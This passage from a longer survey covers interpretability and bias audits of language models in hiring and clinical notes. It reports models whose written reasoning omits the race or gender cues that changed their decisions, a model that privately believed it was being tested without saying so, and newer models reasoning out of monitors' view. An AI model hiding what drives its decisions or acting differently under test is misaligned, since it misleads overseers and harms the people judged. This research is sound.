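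The first two columns also show how the errors were distributed. Let $p$ be the accuracy for male professors and female nurses, and $q$ the accuracy for female professors and male nurses. Profession accuracy is $(p+q)/2$ and gender accuracy is $(p + 1 - q)/2$. For the original classifier, this gives $p$ = 99.3% and $q$ = 24.5%, so it was classifying mainly by gender and only slightly by profession. After the deletions, $p$ was 92.5% and $q$ was 84.5%.

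The human judgements were surprisingly good. For the fourth row, the researchers let a program choose the 55 features using balanced data, which SHIFT doesn't use. Compared with the features a person chose, profession accuracy was the same, but accuracy for the worst group was 13 points lower. Using neurons instead of features worked badly even with the balanced data. The researchers had also planned to run SHIFT on neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

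Retraining the classifier could have undone the repair, since gender still predicted profession perfectly in the training biographies. Retraining had brought back much of the gender gap after Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's vectors. In this experiment, gender accuracy fell slightly further after retraining, perhaps because the deletions covered several layers of the model and left the classifier little gender information to relearn.

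Marks and colleagues say that SHIFT works even when the unwanted signal isn't known in advance. The procedure doesn't require that knowledge, but the people judging the features had designed the experiment and knew that the signal was gender. Pronouns and first names are also among the easiest spurious patterns to recognise. A reader might have had more trouble with a pattern like the house style of Verma's news agency, which was spread across the vocabulary.

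### The same test on larger models

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the test on two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They also tried a faster way to find the important features. It predicts the profession from the features at one layer, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. A person then reads the features with nonzero weights. The table shows accuracy for the worst group.

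| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 76.0% | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, retrained | 89.0% | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| Faster method, retrained | 88.7% | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Twenty keywords | 67.7% | 86.8% | 91.5% |

Deleting features worked much less well on the larger models until the classifier was retrained. Gender was probably not the cause, because gender accuracy after the deletions was only 51.6% on the 2B model and 52.8% on the 9B model. More likely, the deletions biased the classifier towards one of the two professions, which retraining can easily correct.

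The last row shows a simpler method that needs no autoencoder. Someone writes down twenty words related to the two jobs, such as "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and the classifier's only input is how similar each biography is to those words. On the 9B model, this did slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. So on this task, listing relevant words can work about as well as finding and deleting the features that shouldn't matter. Such a list would be harder to write for a task like predicting who will die of pneumonia.

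The number of features a person had to read grew slowly with model size. SHIFT selected 49 features on Pythia-70M and 71 on the 9B model, which is more than a hundred times bigger. The faster method cut the computing time on the 9B model from 908 seconds to 107, but neither figure includes the time a person spent reading the features.

### A feature for Black patients

In clinical notes, the unwanted pattern is harder to separate from the information a doctor needs. In *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran versions of the same two Gemma models, further trained to follow instructions, on hospital discharge summaries from patients who had recorded their race as Black or white. They then used ready-made autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, to find which features best predicted the patient's race. Only 4.3% of the summaries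 mentioned race.

In both models, the feature that best predicted race was one for references to African Americans. By itself, it had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one (random guessing gives 0.5).

The researchers looked at the passages that activated the feature most. Some contained "Black" or "African American", as you would expect. Others were about preterm labour and gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy), which are more common among Black patients. But the feature also responded to cocaine use, imprisonment, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. The researchers found similar associations in a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

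Cocaine and prison turned up in a list of passages, although nobody had asked the models about them. A behavioural audit would have required someone to think of comparing those topics across races. Ahsan and Wallace still had to think of race, because they chose the feature for its ability to predict race.

### Strengthening the feature

A feature's response to "cocaine" doesn't show that it affects the model's answers. To test this, Ahsan and Wallace increased the feature's activity while the model read summaries of 500 hospital stays. If $z_r$ is the feature's activity and $z_{\max}$ is the highest activity of any feature on that input, the new value is

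$$z_r' = z_r + \alpha\, z_{\max}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. They asked the model to state the patient's race, answer whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and give its reasoning.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Black feature: change in share of "yes" answers | +0.51 | +0.80 |
| Black feature: share of answers that state the patient is Black | 1.00 | 0.78 |
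| White feature: change in share of "yes" answers | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| White feature: share of answers that state the patient is white | 0.80 | 1.00 |

These effects are large, partly because the researchers chose the strength $\alpha$ to get many "yes" answers while keeping the text fluent. They made this choice using 100 other summaries. The white feature is a useful comparison because it also changed the stated race but had little effect on the answers.

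Strengthening the feature probably changes more than the patient's race, though the researchers describe race as the only change. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and fights with the police, so strengthening it might directly add a suggestion of violence. It may be a mixed feature, like "red triangle". The association between race and violence is a problem either way, but the experiment doesn't measure how differently the model would treat two patients whose notes differed only in race.

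None of the models' written reasoning contained words such as "African", "Black" or "racial". In one example, the model changed its answer from "no" to "yes" and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. Language models that screen job applicants can leave race out of their reasoning in the same way. In this test, though, the prompt asked for the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning couldn't have influenced the answer. This result is good evidence against trusting explanations written after the answer, but weaker evidence about a chain of thought written before it.

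### Labels that depend on the text

A person who reads features usually relies on short labels, which another language model writes after looking at examples. Neuronpedia, a public website, publishes labels for the Gemma features. Ahsan and Wallace found that many were wrong or too vague for medical text:

| Public label | Label based on clinical notes |
|---|---|
| Vehicle maintenance and repairs | Medical procedures and replacements, often of heart valves or other devices |
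| Highway development and improvements | Access to blood vessels, dialysis and blood flow |
| Items and services that need stock management | Scheduling, communication and discharge of patients |

The public labels have some basis. The first feature seems to respond to replacing parts, which in general text often means car parts, and the second responds to "bypass". But someone using SHIFT on a medical classifier would probably delete a feature labeled as vehicle maintenance because it looked irrelevant, and so remove information about heart surgery. Marks and colleagues also interpreted their features using general text instead of biographies, but this did no harm because "she" and "nurse" mean much the same in both.

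Ahsan and Wallace wrote new labels by giving a larger language model the ten clinical passages that activated each feature most and ten that didn't activate it. They used these labels to find other features related to race or ethnicity, removed false positives by hand, and kept seven features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one.

### Deleting the race features

Deleting the main race feature worked fairly well on a simple task. The researchers asked the models to invent a patient, 500 times for each medical condition, and counted how many were Black. They then tried deleting the feature and, separately, adding an instruction to avoid stereotypes.

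| Condition | Model | No change | Instruction | Feature deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Smaller | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Smaller | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Larger | 99% | 84% | 73% |

They had chosen these conditions because the feature responded strongly to them, so the test favoured deletion. The right percentage is also unclear because two of the conditions are more common among Black patients.

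The realistic tasks used actual hospital summaries and written medical scenarios. For three conditions, the model had to decide whether a patient's history suggested the condition. In a fourth task, it decided whether to give pain medication to patients who all needed it. The researchers made two versions of each case that differed only in whether they described the patient as Black or white, and compared the log-odds of "yes" and "no".

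| Task | Model | Black–white gap in log-odds of "yes" | Effect of deleting the race features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Smaller | 0.15 | None |
| Gestational hypertension | Smaller | 0.18 | Gap fell by 0.03 |
| Pain medication | Smaller | 0.17 | None |
| Uterine fibroids | Larger | 0.51 | Gap fell by 0.05 |
| Pain medication | Larger | −0.20 | None |

The largest gap, 0.51, means the odds of "yes" are about 1.7 times as high for a Black patient. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured white patients. All the gaps were statistically significant. Deleting seven or nine race features barely reduced any of them, and deleting race features in five layers at once didn't help either.

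Adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model not to make assumptions based on race worked better, significantly reducing the gap in four of the five tasks. On cocaine abuse it overcorrected, and the model became more likely to answer "yes" for white patients.

The failure is striking because race was written in the notes. The deleted features should have covered the words "African-American", but most of the words' effect on the answer remained. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race is concentrated in a few features in simple tasks but spread out and mixed with medical concepts in realistic ones. Some of the information about race may also be in the autoencoder's error. The autoencoders were also trained on the original Gemma models, before the extra training to follow instructions, so they may fit the activity of the instruction-trained models less well.

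How researchers chose the features may also matter. Marks and colleagues started from the features that most affected the classifier and asked which were irrelevant. Ahsan and Wallace started from features labelled as related to race, none of which affected the answers much. If race acts through features for pregnancy complications or substance use, for example, a doctor reading the important features would see nothing wrong with them. Ahsan and Wallace point out that a feature is not much help if you then have to work out whether it stands in for race. The same difficulty arose when neutral words in a word embedding kept their gendered neighbours after researchers removed the gender direction.

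### Concepts with no feature

A reader can also miss a pattern because the autoencoder never learned a feature for it. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real language model, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activity made from 3,200 known features.

In the simplest test, all four reconstructed the activity well, but three found almost none of the true features, with BatchTopK matching only 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9%. In a more varied test, TopK found 43% and the others 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were the ones that occurred most often.

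A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that the features are the ones the model uses, just as a high test score was poor evidence that Chang and colleagues' curves were right. The bias towards common features is a particular problem for anyone looking for harmful patterns. Gendered pronouns are common in ordinary text, so an autoencoder will almost certainly have features for them. But a pattern involving a rare disease or a small group of people may have no feature, and a reader has no way to notice that it is missing.

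### From features to written descriptions

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to break a model completely into readable parts. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team used to focus on fully understanding how models work and now concentrates more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

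Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who monitor only a model's text could miss more. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity.

One newer tool produces sentences instead of a list of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Both copies receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. The descriptions can mention a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer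 them from context. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

Drawing the description from the activity itself avoids some of the trouble with fixed labels that someone wrote using other text. But the training rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly reward accuracy, so a description could still be wrong. The researchers checked their main audit findings with other methods. A description that mentions a user's gender also doesn't show that gender affects the answer.

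Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that discards the noisiest parts of the calculation and more reliably finds concepts the model uses in its reasoning.

Some researchers think the problem of unreadable neurons was never as bad as it looked. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for it, and that people can now understand most single neurons even in models with trillions of parameters. In InceptionV1, an early image network and a standard example of the problem, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. After changes to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability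 company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, people could read the model itself, without a second network or its reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues did not find the neurons in Pythia-70M easy to interpret, but that was a very small model and they had older tools.

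## Screening job applicants, from Amazon's tool to language models

Reading features gave mixed results on biographies and clinical notes. In hiring, researchers have learned more from behavioural audits, in which they often give a program two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. Amazon's early tool favoured men, while many recent language models slightly favour women and Black applicants. However, models still rate people lower for writing in African American English. The explanations these models generate for their decisions usually don't mention race or gender.

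### Amazon's abandoned tool

In 2014, Amazon began building programs to score job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, describes the project based on interviews with five anonymous sources. A team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh made 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The training data covered ten years of applications, most from men.

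By 2015, Amazon had realised that its scores for applicants to software developer and other technical jobs weren't gender-neutral. The models penalised résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills, which were common among applicants, and favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

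Dastin doesn't explain how the staff discovered this. But the sources could name individual words, so the team could probably see how much weight some terms had, or had at least tested them.

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the terms it knew about, but according to the sources, the models could still sort people in other discriminatory ways. A reader would immediately question a penalty for "women's" but could easily overlook a bonus for "executed", especially among 50,000 terms. Removing the obvious words can leave the pattern in the remaining words, as it did with Verma's fake-news classifier.

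Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because the tool was biased and partly because it recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

### Ranking résumés by similarity

A newer way to screen résumés uses a text-embedding model, which turns a whole document into one vector, much as word2vec does for a word. An employer can then keep the résumés whose vectors are closest to the job description's. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three such models, all built on the language model Mistral-7B.

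The researchers used 554 real résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. At the top of each résumé they put a first name associated with Black or white men or women, followed by the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. They then selected the 10% of résumés closest to each job description. If names made no difference, the four groups would be selected equally often.

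The models significantly favoured white names in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. They favoured white men's names over Black men's in all 27 tests that compared the two.

These results depend heavily on the choice of names. To reflect the US population, the researchers had picked white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, and the models favored Black names in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. Much of the original gap may therefore come from how rare a name is. The cause makes little difference to an applicant with a rare name, but it matters for repairing the model, because removing a race direction might not change how the model treats rare names.

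The preferences also didn't follow job stereotypes. In some tests the models favoured women's names for engineering jobs, although women hold 15.4% of those jobs in the United States. In the older word embeddings, by contrast, gender associations closely tracked employment.

Wilson and Caliskan doubt that deleting names would solve the problem. They cite research by Parasurama and Sedoc, who found that women's résumés were more likely to include words like "cared" and "volunteered", and men's were more likely to include "repaired" and "competed". Amazon's models had also learned differences in wording between men's and women's résumés.

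### Judging people by their dialect

A person's dialect can also reveal their race. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave language models 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard American English. In one pair, the tweets began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

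The researchers put each tweet into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says [tweet] tends to be", and measured the probability that the model gave to next words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They also ran the test on unpaired tweets, since people who speak different dialects often write about different things.

The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. How strongly a job was associated with African American English explained about 19% of the variation in prestige. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models returned a conviction 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

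When the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most strongly associated them with adjectives that were all positive. Larger models showed less negative stereotypes about African Americans when asked directly, but more negative ones about the dialect. Training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, improved the direct answers but had no clear effect on the dialect results. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter out open racism because they know to look for it, and that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

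The researchers tested the models with Appalachian English and with text containing random errors, and concluded that a general penalty on nonstandard writing couldn't adequately explain the results.

Later models still show the pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 gave lower hireability ratings to texts in African American English, and the difference was statistically significant for 14 of them. Every model also rated the writers of these texts as significantly less educated.

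The size of the effect depends on how the question is asked. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) found little difference when three small models had to choose between two jobs. When the models could name any job, they more often suggested musician or construction worker for African American English, and teacher or journalist for standard English.

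Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found larger differences in ratings when a model rated both tweets in a pair together than when it rated each one separately. This matters for hiring because employers often rank applicants against each other. The researchers also trained models to give both tweets in a pair the same ratings. The training reduced bias on some traits when the models saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement didn't hold consistently in side-by-side comparisons.

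All this evidence comes from short texts, mostly tweets, and people rarely write résumés the way they tweet. The risk is greater if an employer uses a language model to review applicants' social media posts or casual written answers.

### The direction of name bias after 2023

Tests that vary applicants' names give a different result. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 language models with the paired-résumé method that Bertrand and Mullainathan had used on human employers. They used 6,006 real entry-level job postings and made four pairs of applicant profiles for each. The two profiles in a pair were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. The model received the job title, company, location and date, and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second set of pairs compared men's and women's names.

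The table shows the gaps for nine of the models, in percentage points. A positive number means the model favoured white applicants or men. An asterisk marks a gap the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

| Model | Released | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 |
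| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma 4 31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 |

In a field experiment at 108 large US companies, human employers favoured white applicants by 1.6 points. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured them slightly more. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants, and most favoured Black ones.

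Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first overcorrected the bias and then brought it closer to zero. The audit doesn't test this explanation, and its evidence for the earlier period comes from a single model. The gaps also don't shrink steadily, since GLM-5.1, the newest model, has one of the largest racial gaps. The 2026 models were all small or openly available, so the results may not apply to the most capable models.

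To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers used McNemar's test. It ignores pairs in which both applicants got the same answer. If $b$ is the number of pairs where only the white applicant got a "yes", and $c$ is the number where only the Black applicant did, the test calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, which gives 186. For GPT-5.4-mini, they were 871 and 904, which gives 0.6.

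A model with a gap near zero can still be influenced by names. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 1,775 of the 24,024 pairs, or 7.4%. The differences almost cancelled out across the test, but an applicant could still miss an interview because of their name. The overall average could also hide opposite biases in different kinds of job.

In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells widely used screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

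### Realistic prompts and larger gaps

Gao and colleagues told the models very little about the job. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that adding ordinary details can produce much larger gaps.

They took real résumés from people in information technology and changed only the name and pronouns. The models included three of the leading commercial models at the time (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four with downloadable weights, from Google's Gemma family and the French company Mistral. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the researchers averaged the results over all four.

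The instructions seemed to work with a simple prompt, under which the four downloadable models showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points between Black and white applicants. Then the researchers added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for Mistral's model rose from 2 points to 11, and the three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, the averaged gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

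Small changes to the prompt affected the gap in ways that would have been hard to predict. When the commercial models had to write a short explanation before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%.

The gaps stayed about the same size after phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour minorities, were removed from Meta's description. Descriptions of General Motors and the software company Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

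Part of the explanation may be that the four downloadable models accepted between 86% and 95% of applicants with the simple prompt, so few decisions were close enough for a name to matter. With the realistic prompt, Mistral's model accepted only 40%. Most employers reject the majority of applicants, so the realistic results are a better guide to what would happen in practice.

### Inferring race without a name

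Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a line saying that the applicant belonged to a college's alumni technology network. They paired two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory, which have mostly white students, are in the same cities and have broadly comparable academic standing. The downloadable models favoured the applicants from the historically Black colleges.

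A college can signal other things too, such as prestige, so this doesn't prove that the models inferred race. The best evidence that they did comes from a later experiment, in which the researchers edited the models' internal activity. They designed the edit using separate texts that signalled race in other ways, and it also reduced the gap between colleges.

Amazon's tool penalised applicants from two women's colleges, and these models favoured applicants from two Black colleges. The college could act as a proxy for gender or race, so hiding applicants' names would not have made the decisions neutral.

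In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared nine language models with the product of their employer, Eightfold.ai, which sells hiring software. They tested all ten on about 10,000 real applications after removing names and other personal details. For each racial group, they calculated the percentage of applicants whose scores reached a cutoff, then divided the lowest group's percentage by the highest group's. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Eight of the nine language models fell below 0.8, while the company's product had a ratio of 0.957.

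This measures something different from a paired test. Real applicants differ in their experience and qualifications, so unequal pass rates don't show that a model responds to race. With GPT-4o, 65.9% of Black applicants and 68.5% of white applicants reached the cutoff, although the same model favoured Black applicants in Karvonen and Marks's realistic tests. These results are compatible because a model can favour the Black applicant when two résumés are otherwise identical and still pass a smaller share of Black applicants overall.

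### Explanations that leave out race

Employers may not be able to detect bias by reading a model's chain of thought. Karvonen and Marks checked the explanations from three commercial models in conditions where the hiring gap was statistically significant. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or gender as a reason.

They then looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, using its built-in reasoning mode. In one setting, the model recommended interviews for Black applicants and women 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the applicant's race or gender changed the decision, but there was no acknowledgement of either in the model's reasoning.

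In one example, the résumé described an engineer with about 20 years of government and military experience. The model accepted the applicant when the résumé carried the name Tamika Williams, writing that the skills were transferable, but rejected the applicant when the name was Todd Baker, citing the mostly government and military background and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

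A single pair like this proves little, because almost any small change to a résumé can change a close decision. The evidence of bias is that the decisions changed in one direction much more often than the other. Someone reading either explanation alone would have no reason to suspect bias, since each is a plausible argument from facts in the résumé.

This is stronger evidence than Ahsan and Wallace's test on clinical notes, because here the prompt asked for the reasoning before the answer, while in their test the models answered first. Writing out the reasoning removed the gap in one setting, so it did affect the decisions, but it didn't reveal the bias when bias was present. Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more revealing on difficult problems that a model can't solve without writing out the steps. Screening a résumé is easy enough that a model can reach a decision without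 them and then produce a plausible justification.

### Editing race and gender inside the model

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks tried changing the model's internal activity. Their method resembles the removal of the gender direction from word embeddings, but it works while the model is reading a résumé:

1. They run the model on short artificial scenarios about decisions such as hiring and lending, which differ in the race or gender of the person described. At each layer, they average the model's activity for each group, which gives two means, $r_+$ and $r_-$.
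2. They subtract one mean from the other. They divide each number in the result by how much that number normally varies, then scale the whole vector to length 1. This gives the race or gender direction, $u$.
3. They measure how far each group's mean lies along $u$, and take the midpoint $b$.
4. When the model reads a new résumé, they move its activity $v$ to that midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

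Suppose the model's activity along the race direction averages 3 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants, so the midpoint is 2. If the activity for a word in a résumé is 2.7 along that direction, the edit subtracts 0.7 and leaves the activity in other directions unchanged. The researchers made this edit for race and gender at every layer and for every token.

Bolukbasi and colleagues set the component to zero. In early tests, this worked for two of the language models but badly damaged the Gemma 3 models, which sometimes couldn't produce a valid answer. Moving the activity to the midpoint disrupts the model less because the midpoint is a more typical value.

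The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It worked with different companies, with strict selection and with college names, although the scenarios used to find the directions weren't résumés.

This result is much better than what Ahsan and Wallace got by deleting race features from models in the same Gemma family. The tasks were different, so the comparison isn't exact. But an average difference between groups includes every part of the activity that differs between them, whether or not a sparse autoencoder has a feature for it. Editing every layer also makes it harder for later layers to recover the information. Karvonen and Marks cite a study by Nguyen and Tan in which removing race information from two smaller models cut bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompts changed.

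The edit had some side effects. The table shows scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and the share of applicants that each model accepted when given a realistic prompt.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
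| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to the correction of bias. Correcting bias doesn't seem enough to explain the smallest model's rise of 13.5 points. If two groups of equal size differ by 11 points, raising the lower group to match the higher one increases the average by only 5.5 points. The edit probably also made this model less selective in general.

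The method requires access to the model's weights, so the researchers could test it only on the downloadable models. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet would have to rely on the developer to make the edit.

It also requires someone to choose what to remove. Karvonen and Marks already knew that the models responded to race and gender because they had tested the models' outputs. They also briefly tried using sparse autoencoder features to predict which models would become biased in realistic settings. The results were suggestive, but they couldn't draw strong conclusions because they had tested too few models and there were too many possible ways to analyse the data.

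### An automated search for unstated biases

A behavioural audit normally has the same limitation, because someone has to think of what to change. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that step in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They looked for "unverbalized biases", which affect a model's decisions but don't appear among its stated reasons. They use "bias" to mean any systematic effect on decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

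For a concept such as "speaks Spanish", they compare two versions of each application, one that adds or emphasises the concept and one that removes it. Let $D^+$ be the set of applications that the model accepts only with the concept, and $D^-$ the set it accepts only without it. The concept is an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions:

- $D^+$ and $D^-$ differ in size by more than chance would explain, according to McNemar's test.
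- The model's reasoning cites the concept as a factor in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

Mentioning a concept doesn't count as citing it if the model is only repeating the application. Saying that a concept is irrelevant does count.

The search works as follows:

1. A program groups the applications by similarity and picks 30 varied examples. A language model reads them and suggests concepts that might affect the decision. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
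2. A language model writes the two versions of each application. Another checks whether the changes affect anything besides the intended concept. This check eliminated 42% of the suggested concepts.
3. The tested model makes a decision on each version and explains its reasoning. The program drops concepts that the reasoning cites too often.
4. The program tests the remaining concepts on more and more applications, and stops early if a result is already clear or unlikely to become significant.

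Testing many concepts makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance, so the researchers divide the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts. With 50 concepts, the threshold for each would be 0.1%.

They applied the method to seven models, using 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. In hiring, it found unstated gender bias in five models and unstated racial bias in five, without being told to look for either. The hiring effects were mostly between 3 and 5 percentage points. Across all three tasks, every gender bias favoured women and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group.

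The search also found patterns that earlier hand-designed audits hadn't covered. One model, QwQ-32B, accepted applicants 4 percentage points more often if they spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. A follow-up test suggested that the model was responding partly to ethnicity or culture, not just to knowledge of another language. In loan decisions, three models favoured applicants who seemed proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Two of the three also favoured applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

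Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic factors much more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related concept in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Few of its biases therefore counted as unverbalized, but mentioning these factors doesn't make its decisions fairer. In university admissions, for example, its reasoning sometimes cited an applicant's background in their favour.

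To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise particular concepts without saying so. The search detected 85% of these planted biases and always got their direction right. When they repeated the loan search five times on one model, it found gender bias every time and a preference for English proficiency four times.

Some of the individual results are less certain. For a third of the biases, the confidence interval for the effect size includes zero. The rewritten applications may also have changed more than intended, despite the checks. The hiring task used only one software engineering job, so the preference for women might not extend to other occupations.

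Still, the experiment weakens part of the argument for interpretable models. An automated audit that didn't use the models' internal structure found several patterns nobody had thought to test for, including one in Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose weights aren't public. The audit can't repair a model, though, and a person still has to decide whether it is reasonable to favor formal writing when judging a loan application.

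The search is also limited to concepts that a language model suggests. Race, gender and language ability are fairly obvious candidates, but a preference for the verbs "executed" and "captured" is much less obvious. Someone looking through the weights of Amazon's tool might have had a better chance of finding that preference.

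## Whether people notice faults in a model they can read

Someone reading the weights of Amazon's tool could have seen a bonus for "executed" without finding it suspicious. The fourth step in the argument for interpretable models is the assumption that a reader who knows the field will recognise a bad pattern. The doctors on the pneumonia project recognised the asthma rule as one, but a single success doesn't show how often readers miss bad patterns. In experiments, people miss many faults, and seeing how a model works can make them more willing to accept its mistakes. But most of these experiments test people who use a model for one decision at a time, not people who check the whole model before release.

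### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They showed everyone who had a model the same apartments and predictions, and varied only the presentation. In the main design, the model used either two or eight variables, and its formula was either visible or hidden.

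The two-variable formula, in dollars, was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The pricing formula is fairly accurate for ordinary apartments but doesn't account for whether the number of bathrooms makes sense. To test whether people would notice, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $1,050,000 for the bathrooms and $726,000 for the floor area, then subtracts a constant $260,000. The result is about $1.5 million, which is far too high.

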